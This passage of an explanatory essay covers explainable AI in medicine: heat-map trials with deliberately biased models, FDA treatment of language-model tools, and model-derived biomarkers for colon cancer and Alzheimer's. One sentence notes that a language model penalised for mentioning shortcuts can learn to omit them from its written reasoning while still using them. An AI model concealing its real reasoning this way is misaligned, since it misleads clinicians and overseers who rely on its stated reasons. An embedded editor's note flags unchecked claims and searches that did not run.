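A rough calculation shows how often a model could mislead doctors before it did more harm than good. Let p be the share of cases in which the model is biased. With heat maps, the average change in accuracy is:

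4.4 × (1 − p) − 9.1 × p

This reaches zero when p is about 0.33, compared with about 0.20 for the corresponding formula without heat maps. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that the maps would make the model useful over a wider range of p, even though they did little to expose its errors. But the figures are subject to sampling error, and the experiment's mix of cases does not match that of any real hospital.

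The result is troubling because the participants probably had the medical knowledge they needed. Pneumonia is common, and hospital clinicians know that weak bones do not cause it. For a poorly understood disease, they would also have to work out whether the highlighted feature mattered.

### Were the explanations too poor?

One could object that the experiment tested only heat maps, which show where a model found something but not what it found. Jabbour told Malcom and Smith that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means. Someone who has never used a heat map might not realise that a highlighted bone is a reason to distrust the model.

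Participants may also have had good reason to ignore an odd map. Adebayo and colleagues found that heat maps could highlight a hospital tag even when the model did not use it. An odd map can therefore mean that either the model or the map is wrong, and a clinician looking at a single case cannot easily tell which.

Jabbour replied that the study had made the problem easy to see. The biased models' maps focused entirely on areas unrelated to the patient's condition, and she and her colleagues had expected participants to notice. A real shortcut might be subtler. However, The Hospitalist reports that the study used an online survey and that its participants were younger than average. Clinicians who work with the same model for months might learn how it tends to behave, and they might take more care with a real patient. The experiment shows that heat maps don't reliably protect unpractised users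 from a model's errors, but it leaves open how much training would help.

### Trials of other explanations

Some evidence suggests that other explanations are easier to understand. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. The one it considers most rigorous randomly assigned 118 people to one of three types of explanation. Those who saw counterfactual images reported better understanding, more trust and greater satisfaction than the others. But the participants were not medical experts, and greater trust is an advantage only if the model is trustworthy. Participants in Jabbour's experiment would have done better if they had trusted the biased models less.

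In another study in the review, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The last increase was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so extra looks at the scans might also have contributed to the gains. These scores combine cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong, so they can't show whether the heat maps helped surgeons reject wrong predictions.

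*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* compared three kinds of supporting information. Each of its 121 participants saw one of them: figures on the model's general performance, how much each of the patient's features contributed to the prediction, or examples of other cases. Average sensitivity, the share of ill patients they correctly identified, was between 0.60 and 0.62 in every group. It had been 0.10 with a conventional clinical prediction rule.

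The large improvement over the conventional rule suggests that the AI advice was useful, but it is weak evidence that explanations helped. Participants who saw general performance figures, which do not explain individual predictions, identified about as many ill patients as those who saw the reasons for a prediction. A model's performance record may be as useful as its reasoning for helping people decide when to follow it, and is often easier to provide.

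Researchers can also test whether doctors pay attention to the content of an explanation. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which researchers scrambled the explanations for a model's insulin recommendations, so that each contribution was attached to the wrong feature. Experts checked that the scrambled explanations did not describe a rare but plausible case. Doctors then made decisions without knowing that the explanations were false. If doctors are just as confident with a scrambled explanation as with a real one, the explanation is reassuring them without informing them. The test used ten cases, which is too few to settle the matter, but larger trials could use the same control.

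### Wrong answers with sensible reasons

Jabbour's biased models relied on factors that a clinician could in principle recognise as bad reasons for a prediction, but many wrong predictions don't rely on such factors. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)*, a checklist for assessing explanations, warns that the main contributors to a model's correct and incorrect predictions may overlap.

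Suppose a model predicts heart failure in two patients because both are old and breathless and have swollen legs. One has heart failure. The other has pneumonia, and her legs are swollen because of a drug she takes. The explanation is the same for both, and every item in it is medically sensible. The doctor can catch the error only by knowing about the drug and its side effect, and the explanation might discourage the doctor from looking further.

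The checklist recommends comparing many cases. Developers can sort predictions into true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, then calculate how often each feature is among the main contributors, along with its average and spread. In the example, they might find that leg swelling contributes to an unusually large share of the false positives, and could then investigate those patients' medication. A doctor with one patient has no such set of cases to compare, so an explanation that is of little use at the bedside may still help someone auditing the model.

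### The argument that explanations offer false reassurance

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made the best-known case against relying on explanations in patient care in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021). They argue that current methods cannot reassure a doctor that a particular prediction is right.

They argue in part that the doctor has to guess what the model found in the highlighted area, and will tend to assume it was whatever the doctor would have noticed there. A map that highlights the expected area can therefore increase the doctor's confidence in the model without providing much evidence that the model is right.

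Ghassemi and colleagues also point out that a post-hoc explanation is itself an approximation, which can be wrong even when the prediction is right. A doctor who uses one to check a model therefore has to question both the explanation and the prediction. They would put more effort into thorough validation, including tests in different groups of patients, but they still think explanations can help developers and auditors examine a model's general behaviour.

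Supporters of explanations can point to model errors that explanations have exposed. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from many recorded variables. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death, presumably because priests visit when staff or relatives already expect the patient to die. If visiting habits changed, the predictions could become wrong, and a doctor who relied on them might act too slowly or give unnecessary treatment. The article argues that clinicians should help evaluate models throughout their use, as they already help monitor drug side effects.

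The two positions are closer than they seem. Someone found the priest by examining the model as a whole, a use that Ghassemi and colleagues accept. This does not show that a doctor treating one patient would have noticed the problem. Jabbour's results support Ghassemi and colleagues on that point, and she recommended careful validation to find biased models before hospitals use them. Comparing results by age, for example, could reveal a model that diagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80, without relying on each doctor to notice a strange map.

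Validation has limits too, as the COVID-19 networks and the health-cost algorithm showed. When the available data contain the same error as the model, inspecting the model might still reveal the error to someone who knows enough to recognise it and has time to investigate.

### Reasons written by language models

Language models can explain their recommendations in ordinary sentences, which are more familiar to doctors than heat maps. For a patient with chest pain, a model might recommend a heart test and cite the patient's age, symptoms and blood results. The doctor can check these facts against the record and compare the argument with a guideline.

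American regulators have not yet decided how to handle such systems. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, including language models, and noted that these devices may bring new risks. By early November, the agency had received hundreds of comments from patients, health providers and companies, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026).

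The January guidance already covers one task that a language model could do. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules against software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's written findings, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on guidelines, for a professional to review and revise. The law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) treats this as a sign of openness to generative AI. It also stresses that the software must not analyse the image itself or base a diagnostic recommendation on poorly understood sources.

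A model's written explanation can be medically sound without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. For example, if developers penalise a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, it can learn to leave them out while still using them. A doctor who reads a sound argument for pneumonia therefore cannot be sure that the model would have answered differently without the symptoms it mentions.

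Doctors may not need to know how a program works internally if they can check the argument for its recommendation. When a program recommends a treatment for kidney disease and shows that the patient meets the criteria in a guideline, the doctor can check the match directly, as with a colleague's advice. The FDA relies heavily on this kind of evidence in its examples. It counts one program for choosing depression treatments as a device because the program does not provide the full reports of the studies behind its list or identify which studies best match the patient.

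Doctors need existing guidelines or studies to check a model's explanation against. If the model bases its answer on a sign that no one has studied, they have no accepted source to compare it with. A language model might still write a plausible mechanism for the sign, and a doctor could mistake this speculation for established knowledge. Testing the mechanism would take new research, such as an experiment that changes the sign or a study of whether it predicts outcomes in other patients.

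<!-- Note for the editor, not for print: (1) The confidence intervals for Jabbour 2023 are missing because the JAMA article was off limits and the two news accounts give none. (2) The summary of Ghassemi and colleagues, the AI Act's general transparency duty, the credit-law clause and the Sepsis Watch clause rest on general knowledge, not on pages read for this section; please check them. No direct published replies to Ghassemi were read. (3) The brief asked for a sentence on Google's October 2026 report. The report was not among the pages read, so the text makes only the general point about penalised reasoning, from general knowledge. (4) The brief asked for randomised studies from 2025 and 2026 of flawed language-model advice. None were found because those searches did not run, so that part of the brief is still open. -->

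## A colon cancer marker that pathologists learned from a model

A sign missing from medical guidelines can still become medical knowledge if people learn to recognise it and then test it in new patients. Researchers at Google and European hospitals did this with a pattern in colorectal cancer that they first found using an opaque model.

### Patients with the same stage and different outcomes

Doctors plan treatment for colorectal cancer mainly by its stage, which describes how deep the tumour has grown and whether it has reached the lymph nodes or other organs. A stage II tumour has grown through the muscle of the bowel wall but has not reached the lymph nodes, while a stage III tumour has reached them. Surgeons remove the tumour in both cases, and patients with stage III usually have chemotherapy afterwards. Only a small share of stage II patients benefit from chemotherapy, and its side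 effects can be severe, so doctors would like to give it only to those at high risk. Stage alone doesn't identify these patients, because people with the same stage can have very different outcomes.

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths from colorectal cancer using the stained tissue slides that pathologists examine after surgery. They used 27,300 slides from 3,652 patients and did not specify which tissue features the model should use. They then tested the model on 1,239 patients from the same period and 738 more recent ones. All the slides came from the Medical University of Graz in Austria, so this was not external validation.

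The model has two networks. The first finds the areas of each slide that contain tumour. The second takes patches about half a millimetre across from those areas, turns each patch into a list of numbers, averages the lists and calculates a single risk score for the patient.

Training on survival times is awkward because many patients are still alive when the records end. Wulczyn and colleagues used a standard solution, which compares each patient who died of the cancer with everyone still under observation at that moment. If f(X) is the score for a patient with slides X, training makes this product as large as possible:

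∏ᵢ e^f(Xᵢ) / Σⱼ e^f(Xⱼ)

The product covers every patient i who died of the cancer. The sum covers every patient j still under observation when patient i died, including patient i. Suppose three patients remain and their values of e^f(X) are 4, 2 and 2. If the patient with the value 4 dies next, the fraction is 4/8, or 0.5. The training program can increase it by raising that patient's score or lowering the other two patients' scores. Patients who outlive the study still count, because they appear in the sum for every death while they were under observation.

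The model predicted death from the cancer within five years with a modest AUROC of 0.70 in the first test group and 0.69 in the second. Adding the model's score to nine features that doctors already record, such as age and tumour grade, raised the AUROC from about 0.68 to 0.73 in the first group and to 0.72 in the second. The score also separated patients at the same stage by risk. Among the more recent stage II patients, five-year survival from the cancer was 86% in the model's low-risk group and 57% in its high-risk group.

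### From a risk score to a visible pattern

The nine known features explained only 18% of the variation in the model's scores. To find out what else the model was using, Wulczyn and colleagues used a different network, which had been trained on ordinary photographs to judge which images look alike. They applied it to 100,000 patches of tumour, and a clustering program sorted the patches into 200 groups by similarity. Unlike some other searches for biomarkers, this method does not read features from the survival model's internal activity.

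For each patient, the researchers calculated the percentage of tumour patches that fell into each group, p₁ to p₂₀₀, and fitted a formula to the model's scores:

score ≈ a + b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + … + b₂₀₀p₂₀₀

The 200 groups together explained 73% of the variation in one test set and 80% in the other. The ten most informative groups, which are a fairer comparison with the nine known features, explained 57% and 61%.

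Pathologists then described typical patches from those ten groups. Much of what they saw was familiar. The high-risk groups tended to show small clusters of abnormal-looking cells, and the low-risk groups showed more orderly glands. One low-risk group contained out-of-focus patches. Blur is not a sign of disease, so the model may have used it as a shortcut, although it was significantly associated with the score only in the first test group. Written descriptions make possible shortcuts like this easy to spot.

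Patches in another group showed small clusters of moderately to highly abnormal tumour cells next to a substantial amount of fat. Wulczyn and colleagues named this the tumour-adipose feature, or TAF. The model gave these patches an average score of 2.76, while no other group in the top ten averaged more than 0.97. Patches with cancer cells inside small vessels, an established warning sign, averaged 1.03. The amount of TAF alone predicted five-year deaths with an AUROC of 0.66 in the first test group and 0.68 in the second, close to the full model's performance.

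TAF predicted survival even among patients whose tumours were all in the same depth category, so the depth recorded in staging does not fully explain the link. Depth was an obvious possible explanation because fat surrounds much of the bowel, and a tumour next to fat may simply have grown deep.

Five of the researchers, two of them pathologists, then tested whether people could recognise the feature. They studied 50 examples, practised on 50 more patches with feedback, and then judged 200 others, half of which the clustering program had classed as TAF. The two pathologists matched the program on 87.0% and 90.5% of patches, and the other three on 90.0% to 95.5%. The pathologists agreed with each other on 93.5%, more often than either agreed with the program, so they may have learned a slightly different feature from the one the program had grouped.

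### Scoring the feature under a microscope

Wulczyn and colleagues had singled out TAF after running the model on their test patients, so the feature needed testing in new patients. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested it in 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied example images, then scored the original glass slides under ordinary microscopes without using the model or knowing the patients' outcomes. They recorded whether TAF was absent, present in one spot, present in several spots or widespread.

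They gave the same score in 72% of cases. On the simpler question of whether TAF was widespread, they agreed in 90%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because most patients did not have widespread TAF. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The readers' kappa was 0.69, where 0 means they agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always agree. L'Imperio and colleagues cite kappas of 0.23 to 0.28 for cancer cells inside vessels, a feature that pathologists already report routinely.

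The table shows how survival varied with the amount of TAF, after adjustment for stage. A hazard ratio of 2 means patients in a group died at twice the rate of patients without TAF. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| TAF | Patients | Hazard ratio, death from any cause | Hazard ratio, death from the cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 138 | 1 | 1 |
| One spot | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
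| Several spots | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

L'Imperio and colleagues describe the association as depending on the quantity of TAF, but only widespread TAF was associated with worse survival. Their main planned analysis combined "several spots" with "widespread" and found a significant difference in deaths from any cause (hazard ratio 1.55) but not in deaths from the cancer (1.86, with an interval from 0.95 to 3.62). The study recorded only 36 cancer deaths, so the estimate for those deaths is imprecise. Adjusting for age, sex, tumour grade and several other known factors barely changed the hazard ratio for widespread TAF and death from any cause, which fell from 1.87 to 1.79.

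This was external validation in another country, but it involved only one hospital and two readers. Google also helped design the study and analyse its data. Google's *Learning from deep learning* (2023) describes the work as the first demonstration, to the company's knowledge, that medical experts can learn new prognostic features from machine learning.

### A similar sign that pathologists found themselves

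Pathologists were describing nearly the same feature without a model. *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA)* (Martin, Grosser and colleagues, 2021) was published five months after the paper by Wulczyn and colleagues. A growing tumour often provokes inflammation or scar-like tissue around it. SARIFA is a place at the tumour's advancing edge where this barrier is missing, so that a tumour gland or a cluster of at least five tumour cells directly touches fat cells. A tumour with at least one such place is SARIFA-positive. Of the 449 colon cancers in the study, 25% were positive.

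TAF requires tumour cells to be near fat, and SARIFA requires them to touch it. To measure the overlap, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, re-examined the image patches from the original TAF study. The team included people who had worked on each feature. All 25 of the most typical TAF patches showed direct contact, as did 67% of the 175 TAF patches overall. None of the 125 patches without TAF showed it. In the rest of the TAF patches, a strip of other tissue or mucus often separated the tumour from the fat. A few had no tumour cells beside the fat, only inflammation or clusters of nerve cells that resembled tumour cells.

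So SARIFA is close to a stricter version of TAF, and Reitsam and colleagues suspected that the added strictness is what matters. Of 138 SARIFA-negative tumours in a public American collection, 45 had TAF, and those patients did not have significantly worse survival. But the groups were small, and survival tended to be shorter with TAF. The comparison also counted any amount of TAF, whereas the Italian pathologists had found worse survival only when it was widespread.

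The scoring rules conflict too. A single point of contact makes a tumour SARIFA-positive, yet one spot of TAF carried no detectable extra risk in Monza. Perhaps many of those spots lacked direct contact, or 26 patients were too few to show an effect. Scoring both features in the same large group of patients would help settle this.

The evidence that SARIFA predicts survival is now much stronger than the evidence for TAF. Foersch, Harb and colleagues (2025), in *Stroma areactive invasion front areas (SARIFA) in 1,298 pT3/pT4 colorectal cancers*, studied only tumours that had grown deep enough to reach the fat, which makes the study a good test of whether SARIFA merely indicates depth. SARIFA-positive patients died of their cancer at 3.72 times the rate of the others, and at 1.73 times the rate after adjustment for stage and other known features. Much of the raw difference, but not all, therefore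 overlapped with features that pathologists already record.

*Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined seven groups with 5,932 patients in total and found an adjusted hazard ratio of 1.77 (1.55–2.01) for death from the cancer. The results were consistent across the groups, but all the studies looked back at existing cases, and there were too few studies to check whether researchers had left disappointing results unpublished.

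A second opaque model provides similar evidence. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined the scores of a survival model that some of the same researchers had earlier trained on patients in Germany. In 349 patients with complete data, the odds of a high-risk score were about eight times higher for SARIFA-positive tumours, after adjusting for depth and lymph node involvement. It seems unlikely that both models picked up contact with fat because of a quirk in the slides from Graz.

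This agreement also weakens the claim that people needed a model to find the sign, since pathologists found a version of it by looking. The model's contribution was to pick it out from many patterns without anyone suggesting that fat was important.

### Why contact with fat might matter

The leading hypothesis is that tumour cells take fatty acids from neighbouring fat cells and use them as fuel. In the American collection, Reitsam and colleagues found that two genes involved in handling fatty acids, *CD36* and *FABP4*, were more active in tumours with TAF. High activity of either gene was also associated with worse survival on most measures.

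One weakness of this evidence is that the researchers measured gene activity in whole pieces of tissue, and fat cells also use these genes. A sample with more fat could therefore show more activity even if the cancer cells had not changed. The genes that were more active in tumours with direct contact included *ADIPOQ*, which carries the instructions for a hormone made by fat cells. There is some evidence from the tumour cells themselves, since *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA): a novel histopathologic biomarker* (2024) cites earlier work that found increased fatty-acid metabolism in the tumour cells of SARIFA-positive stomach cancers. But in another group of stomach cancers, *SARIFA Is Associated with Lymph Node Metastases* (2025) reports a significant difference for only one of two genes, *CD36*, and neither gene's activity was related to survival.

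Other explanations involve the immune system or the tissue around the tumour. Tapiainen, Sirniö and colleagues (2025), in *Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Areas (SARIFA), tumour immune microenvironment, and survival*, found fewer T cells, which can attack tumours, in Finnish patients' SARIFA-positive cancers. A weak immune response might allow the tumour to touch the fat, or the contact might weaken the response. *The Association of SARIFA with Poor Prognosis and Aggressive Tumor Phenotypes* (2026) reports that SARIFA-positive tumours also produce more of certain proteins involved in breaking down the material between cells. This could explain why no barrier separates them from the fat, in which case the contact might be a by-product of an aggressive tumour and do no harm itself.

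Examining more slides cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The most relevant experiments so far were in ovarian cancer, where blocking FABP4 reduced tumours in laboratory models. A similar experiment in colorectal cancer could test whether the supply of fat makes the tumour more dangerous.

### What people gained from a visible feature

The knee-pain networks in the earlier studies also seemed to detect something that doctors had missed, but nobody could say what it was. With TAF, pathologists could look at the patches, object that some showed nerve cells, and compare the feature with a stricter definition. Other researchers could look for it in old slides and relate it to gene activity without the model.

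The 200 groups only approximate the model's scores, and Wulczyn and colleagues did not alter images to prove that fat next to tumour cells caused the high ones. That would be a serious gap if the aim were to check the model. But because the feature is visible, L'Imperio and colleagues could test it directly against patients' survival, and their result would still be valid even if the model had been responding to something else in the same patches.

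Pathologists could learn this feature partly because it combines tumour cells and fat, which they already recognise. They only had to learn that the combination was important. A subtle texture with no familiar parts would have been harder to describe or teach. The feature also doesn't capture all of the model's information, since even all 200 groups together left 20% to 27% of the variation in its scores unexplained.

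### From prognosis to treatment

A prognostic sign identifies patients who are likely to do badly. To choose a treatment, doctors need a predictive sign, which identifies patients who will benefit from that treatment more than other patients will. A dangerous tumour can also resist chemotherapy, in which case more chemotherapy would only add side effects.

Reitsam, Offermans and colleagues (2025), in *Prognostic and Predictive Value of SARIFA-status Within Molecular Subgroups of Colorectal Cancer*, examined whether SARIFA status predicted benefit from further treatment in 730 Dutch patients with stage III or IV cancer. Some had surgery alone, and others had surgery and further treatment, mostly chemotherapy. Further treatment was associated with a 41% lower rate of death from the cancer in SARIFA-positive patients (hazard ratio 0.59, 0.44–0.79) and a 19% lower rate in SARIFA-negative patients,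 which was not statistically significant (0.81, 0.59–1.09).

A direct test found no significant difference in the effect of treatment between SARIFA-positive and SARIFA-negative patients (p = 0.30), so the results don't show that only SARIFA-positive patients benefit. Deaths from any cause were also significantly lower with treatment in both groups. However, doctors had chosen who received it, so the treated patients may have been healthier to begin with, and there were too few stage II patients to tell whether treatment helps them. The benefit for SARIFA-positive patients is also uncertain because predictions from gene activity suggest that their tumours may resist oxaliplatin, a common chemotherapy drug for this cancer.

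Opaque models may affect treatment sooner. The ASCO Post's *Validation of Pathology AI Integration Tool for Risk Stratification* (2025) describes interim results from a nationwide Dutch test of CAPAI, which combines a model's analysis of the slides with standard pathology. The patients had locally advanced colon cancer and had not received chemotherapy after surgery, so the study can measure how they fared without it but not how much it would have helped them.

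A fairly cheap next step for SARIFA and TAF would be for pathologists to score stored slides from finished trials that randomly assigned patients to chemotherapy or observation, then compare the benefit in patients with and without the sign. Reitsam and colleagues recommend this for SARIFA. They also caution that in QUASAR, one such trial, the amount of supporting tissue inside the tumour did not predict who would respond to the chemotherapy drug fluorouracil, even though other research had linked the amount of this tissue to the cancer's return.

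## An Alzheimer's blood marker found inside a model

Pathologists could learn to recognise the colon cancer feature because it was visible on a slide. Many other measurements of the body can't be seen, so researchers need another way to find out what a model has learned from them. On 28 January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the neuroscience company Prima Mente published an attempt to do this with a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that the model relied mainly on the lengths of DNA fragments, which researchers had not systematically studied as a sign of the disease.

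### DNA fragments in the blood

When cells die, some of their DNA enters the bloodstream in short pieces called cell-free DNA. These pieces carry clues about the cells they came from.

Methylation is the attachment of small chemical tags, called methyl groups, to cytosine, one of the four DNA letters. The tags help control which genes a cell uses. A brain cell and an immune cell have nearly the same DNA sequence but different patterns of tags, so the tags on a DNA fragment can indicate what kind of cell it came from.

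Fragment length is also informative because it varies with how a cell packs its DNA and how it dies. DNA in a cell winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, and enzymes cut the exposed stretches between spools more easily than the DNA on them. Most fragments in blood plasma are therefore pieces that a nucleosome protected, as *Cell-free DNA fragmentomics for preeclampsia risk assessment* explains. About 147 base pairs (pairs of DNA letters) wrap around the core of a nucleosome, and a fragment that includes some neighbouring DNA is typically about 167 base pairs long. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths to look for early tumours, but research on cell-free DNA in Alzheimer's had concentrated on methylation.

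### The model and the patients

*Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (Niki, Nalmpantis and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of a model called Pleiades. The largest has 7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Prima Mente trained them on a private collection of human DNA totalling 1.9 trillion tokens, each either one DNA letter or a mark showing that a methyl group is present. Pleiades first learned to predict the next token in a sequence and then to reconstruct sequences, and neither task involved a diagnosis. According to *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, the largest version beat the smaller ones and models trained only on DNA letters at tasks such as finding the elements that regulate genes.

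Prima Mente's researchers trained a separate classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's. They used blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's. The patients and the healthy controls were similar in age and sex. The samples contained over 30 billion DNA fragments, and the researchers kept only those from regions of the genome where methylation differs between cell types relevant to the disease.

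Pleiades turns each fragment into a list of numbers. The classifier combines the lists from all of a person's fragments in each region, then combines the regional lists into a single list that it uses to make a prediction for that person. Each prediction therefore draws on a huge number of fragments, and nobody can tell from the prediction alone which property of the fragments was responsible.

### Probes, features and attribution

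The researchers began with probes, which are small models that try to recover a known property from a larger model's internal numbers. If Pleiades represents a fragment by the numbers h₁, h₂ and so on, a simple probe for length has the form:

estimated length = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

Researchers fit the probe's weights on some fragments and test it on others. If its estimates are accurate, the internal numbers contain information about length. The probes accurately recovered both length and methylation from the last layer of Pleiades, which feeds the disease classifier, but were less successful at identifying which part of the genome a fragment came from.

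A probe shows that information is available to the classifier, but the classifier may ignore it. To find out what the classifier used, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of simpler components called features. For each fragment, it approximates the whole list of numbers h as:

h ≈ c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ

Here c is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern of activity, called a feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in the fragment. Training makes the approximation as close as possible while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero, so each fragment has only a few active features. Researchers can then try to work out what the fragments with a strong feature have in common. The team trained the autoencoder on cell-free DNA from Pleiades's original training data, without using the patients' diagnoses.

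The last step was attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to the classifier's output f. In its simplest form, the contribution of feature k is:

aₖ · ∂f/∂aₖ

This multiplies the feature's strength by how fast the output rises with it, much as the COVID-19 saliency maps did with pixel brightness. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

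The researchers had expected methylation to dominate. However, a feature that correlates with length may also carry other information. In *FinaleMe*, Liu, Reed and colleagues (2024) predicted methylation from the fragmentation patterns of cell-free DNA, so methylation and fragmentation are not independent. Attribution measures the effect of a small change in a feature, which can differ from the effect of removing it. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection* reports that the team also removed the main signals from the model to look for weaker signals that the main ones had masked.

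The team then looked at how Pleiades represents fragment length. When they compressed its internal numbers to three dimensions, the fragments lay in order of length along a U-shaped curve. They measured how sharply the curve bends at each point, because they thought Pleiades might represent some lengths in more detail than others. The paper is inconsistent about what they found at 167 base pairs, which the results section gives as a point of minimum curvature and the discussion describes as a peak, along with 147.

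In either case, we learn little about Alzheimer's from the curve. Learning where enzymes usually cut DNA would help a model predict fragments from healthy people as much as from patients. The special lengths suggest that Pleiades learned something true about nucleosomes, but they don't show whether the disease changes fragment lengths.

### A formula with eleven measures

The researchers tested the idea without Pleiades by building a logistic regression model from fragment lengths alone. They calculated seven measures, such as the average length and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core, in each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 candidate features.

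The researchers then replaced each region's average fragment length with its rank among the same person's regions. Suppose the averages in three regions are 160, 165 and 172 base pairs. If one laboratory's method made every fragment five base pairs shorter, the averages would change but their order would not. Ranking therefore removes differences between laboratories that affect all regions equally.

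With 2,478 candidates and only 81 people, some measures will separate patients from controls by luck. Even if none were related to Alzheimer's, about 124 would pass the usual 5% significance test. To guard against this, the researchers repeated the selection on 100 resampled versions of the training group and kept only measures chosen at least 90 times. Eleven met this threshold, and shares of unusually short fragments were over-represented among them. The regions came from all four cell types the researchers had included, both neural and immune.

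Resampling protects against results that depend on a few unusual people, but not against a bias that runs through the whole group, because every resampled version contains the same bias. To check for that kind of bias, the researchers tested the formula on 25 people from OPTIMA, the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing. The OPTIMA group differed from the training group mainly in age, in how doctors had made the diagnosis, and in any effects of sample collection and sequencing. OPTIMA is a separate study, so this counts as external validation, but both groups came from Oxford.

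For comparison, the researchers ran the same selection process on measures of methylation and on estimates of how much DNA came from each cell type.

| Measures in the formula | AUROC in OPTIMA (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 (0.56–0.95) |
| Methylation | 0.55 (0.29–0.79) |
| Cell type | 0.54 (0.31–0.78) |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 (0.67–0.99) |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 (0.65–0.96) |
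| All three | 0.84 (0.66–0.97) |

### What 25 people can show

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, which is some evidence that the formula does better than guessing in OPTIMA, though it could perform anywhere from slightly better than guessing to very well.

Goodfire also concludes that fragment length generalises better than the older kinds of marker, but the evidence for this is weaker. The interval for methylation reaches 0.79, so methylation could be as good as fragment length, though the data are also compatible with its being useless.

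Two formulas can have overlapping intervals and still differ in performance. The best comparison would be an interval for the difference between them that accounts for both being tested on the same 25 people, but Goodfire gives only a separate interval for each formula. A rough calculation from those intervals, treating the two estimates as independent, gives a difference of 0.23, with an interval from about −0.09 to 0.55. Fragment length probably performs better, but a difference of this size could easily arise by chance.

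It is even less clear that the other measures add anything to fragment length. Including them raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.84, but if 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by 1/12, or about 0.08. The researchers also tried several combinations on the same people, so the best AUROC is probably a little too high.

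The final formula scored 0.51 (0.41–0.62) on a separate set of Parkinson's data, no better than guessing. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the marker may be specific to Alzheimer's and might help doctors tell the two diseases apart. That would be useful, since a general marker of brain cell death might well respond to both. But a formula that depended on some peculiarity of the Oxford samples would probably fail on the Parkinson's data too. A better test would be to take patients with either disease from the same clinics, process their blood the same way, and see whether the formula can distinguish the two groups.

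### Disease or sample handling

The researchers acknowledge that interpretability can identify what drives a model's predictions, but not whether that factor reflects the biology of the disease or an artefact of data collection. Fragment length might track Alzheimer's or something else that differed between patients and controls.

Blood handling is an obvious candidate. If a tube stands too long before a laboratory separates the plasma, white blood cells break open and release DNA, much of it in long pieces. If patients gave blood at a busy memory clinic, while healthy volunteers gave theirs at a research centre that processed it at once, the two groups' DNA fragments could differ even if the disease had no effect on the fragments. Ranking might not remove the difference, because the extra DNA would come from one cell type, and the researchers had chosen regions that differ between cell types.

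The OPTIMA result makes some explanations of this sort less likely, because a quirk of one batch of samples in the training study should not help the formula in a different study. But if both studies handled patients' blood differently from controls' blood, and did so in similar ways, the bias would carry over, as some shortcuts did between collections of COVID-19 X-rays. Patients may also differ from controls in medication, infections or general frailty, and matching by age and sex does not remove those differences.

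Researchers can look for technical bias inside a model too. *Integrative modeling of tumor genomes and epigenomes for enhanced cancer diagnosis* describes a cancer model that also uses cell-free DNA. Its developers grouped blood samples by how much each feature had contributed to the prediction, and the samples clustered by whether the person had cancer, not by which study they came from. The developers took this as confirmation that the model had learned biology. The result is reassuring, but some of that clustering would be expected in any accurate model, because the contributions produce its predictions. The check also would not expose a bias that affected patients and controls differently within every study.

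For the Alzheimer's marker, the researchers checked which genes lay near the informative regions and found some known risk genes and others that could plausibly be involved. This is weak support because they had picked the regions from cell types relevant to Alzheimer's, so some connection to the disease was likely whichever regions the formula used. They say further work must establish whether the regions control those genes and whether they play any causal role.

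Unlike with the asthma rule, doctors had nothing to check this pattern against, because nobody knew whether Alzheimer's should shorten DNA fragments. Someone checking Pleiades for shortcuts could reasonably have concluded from the nine features that the classifier was measuring how the laboratory had prepared the samples.

### What opening the model contributed

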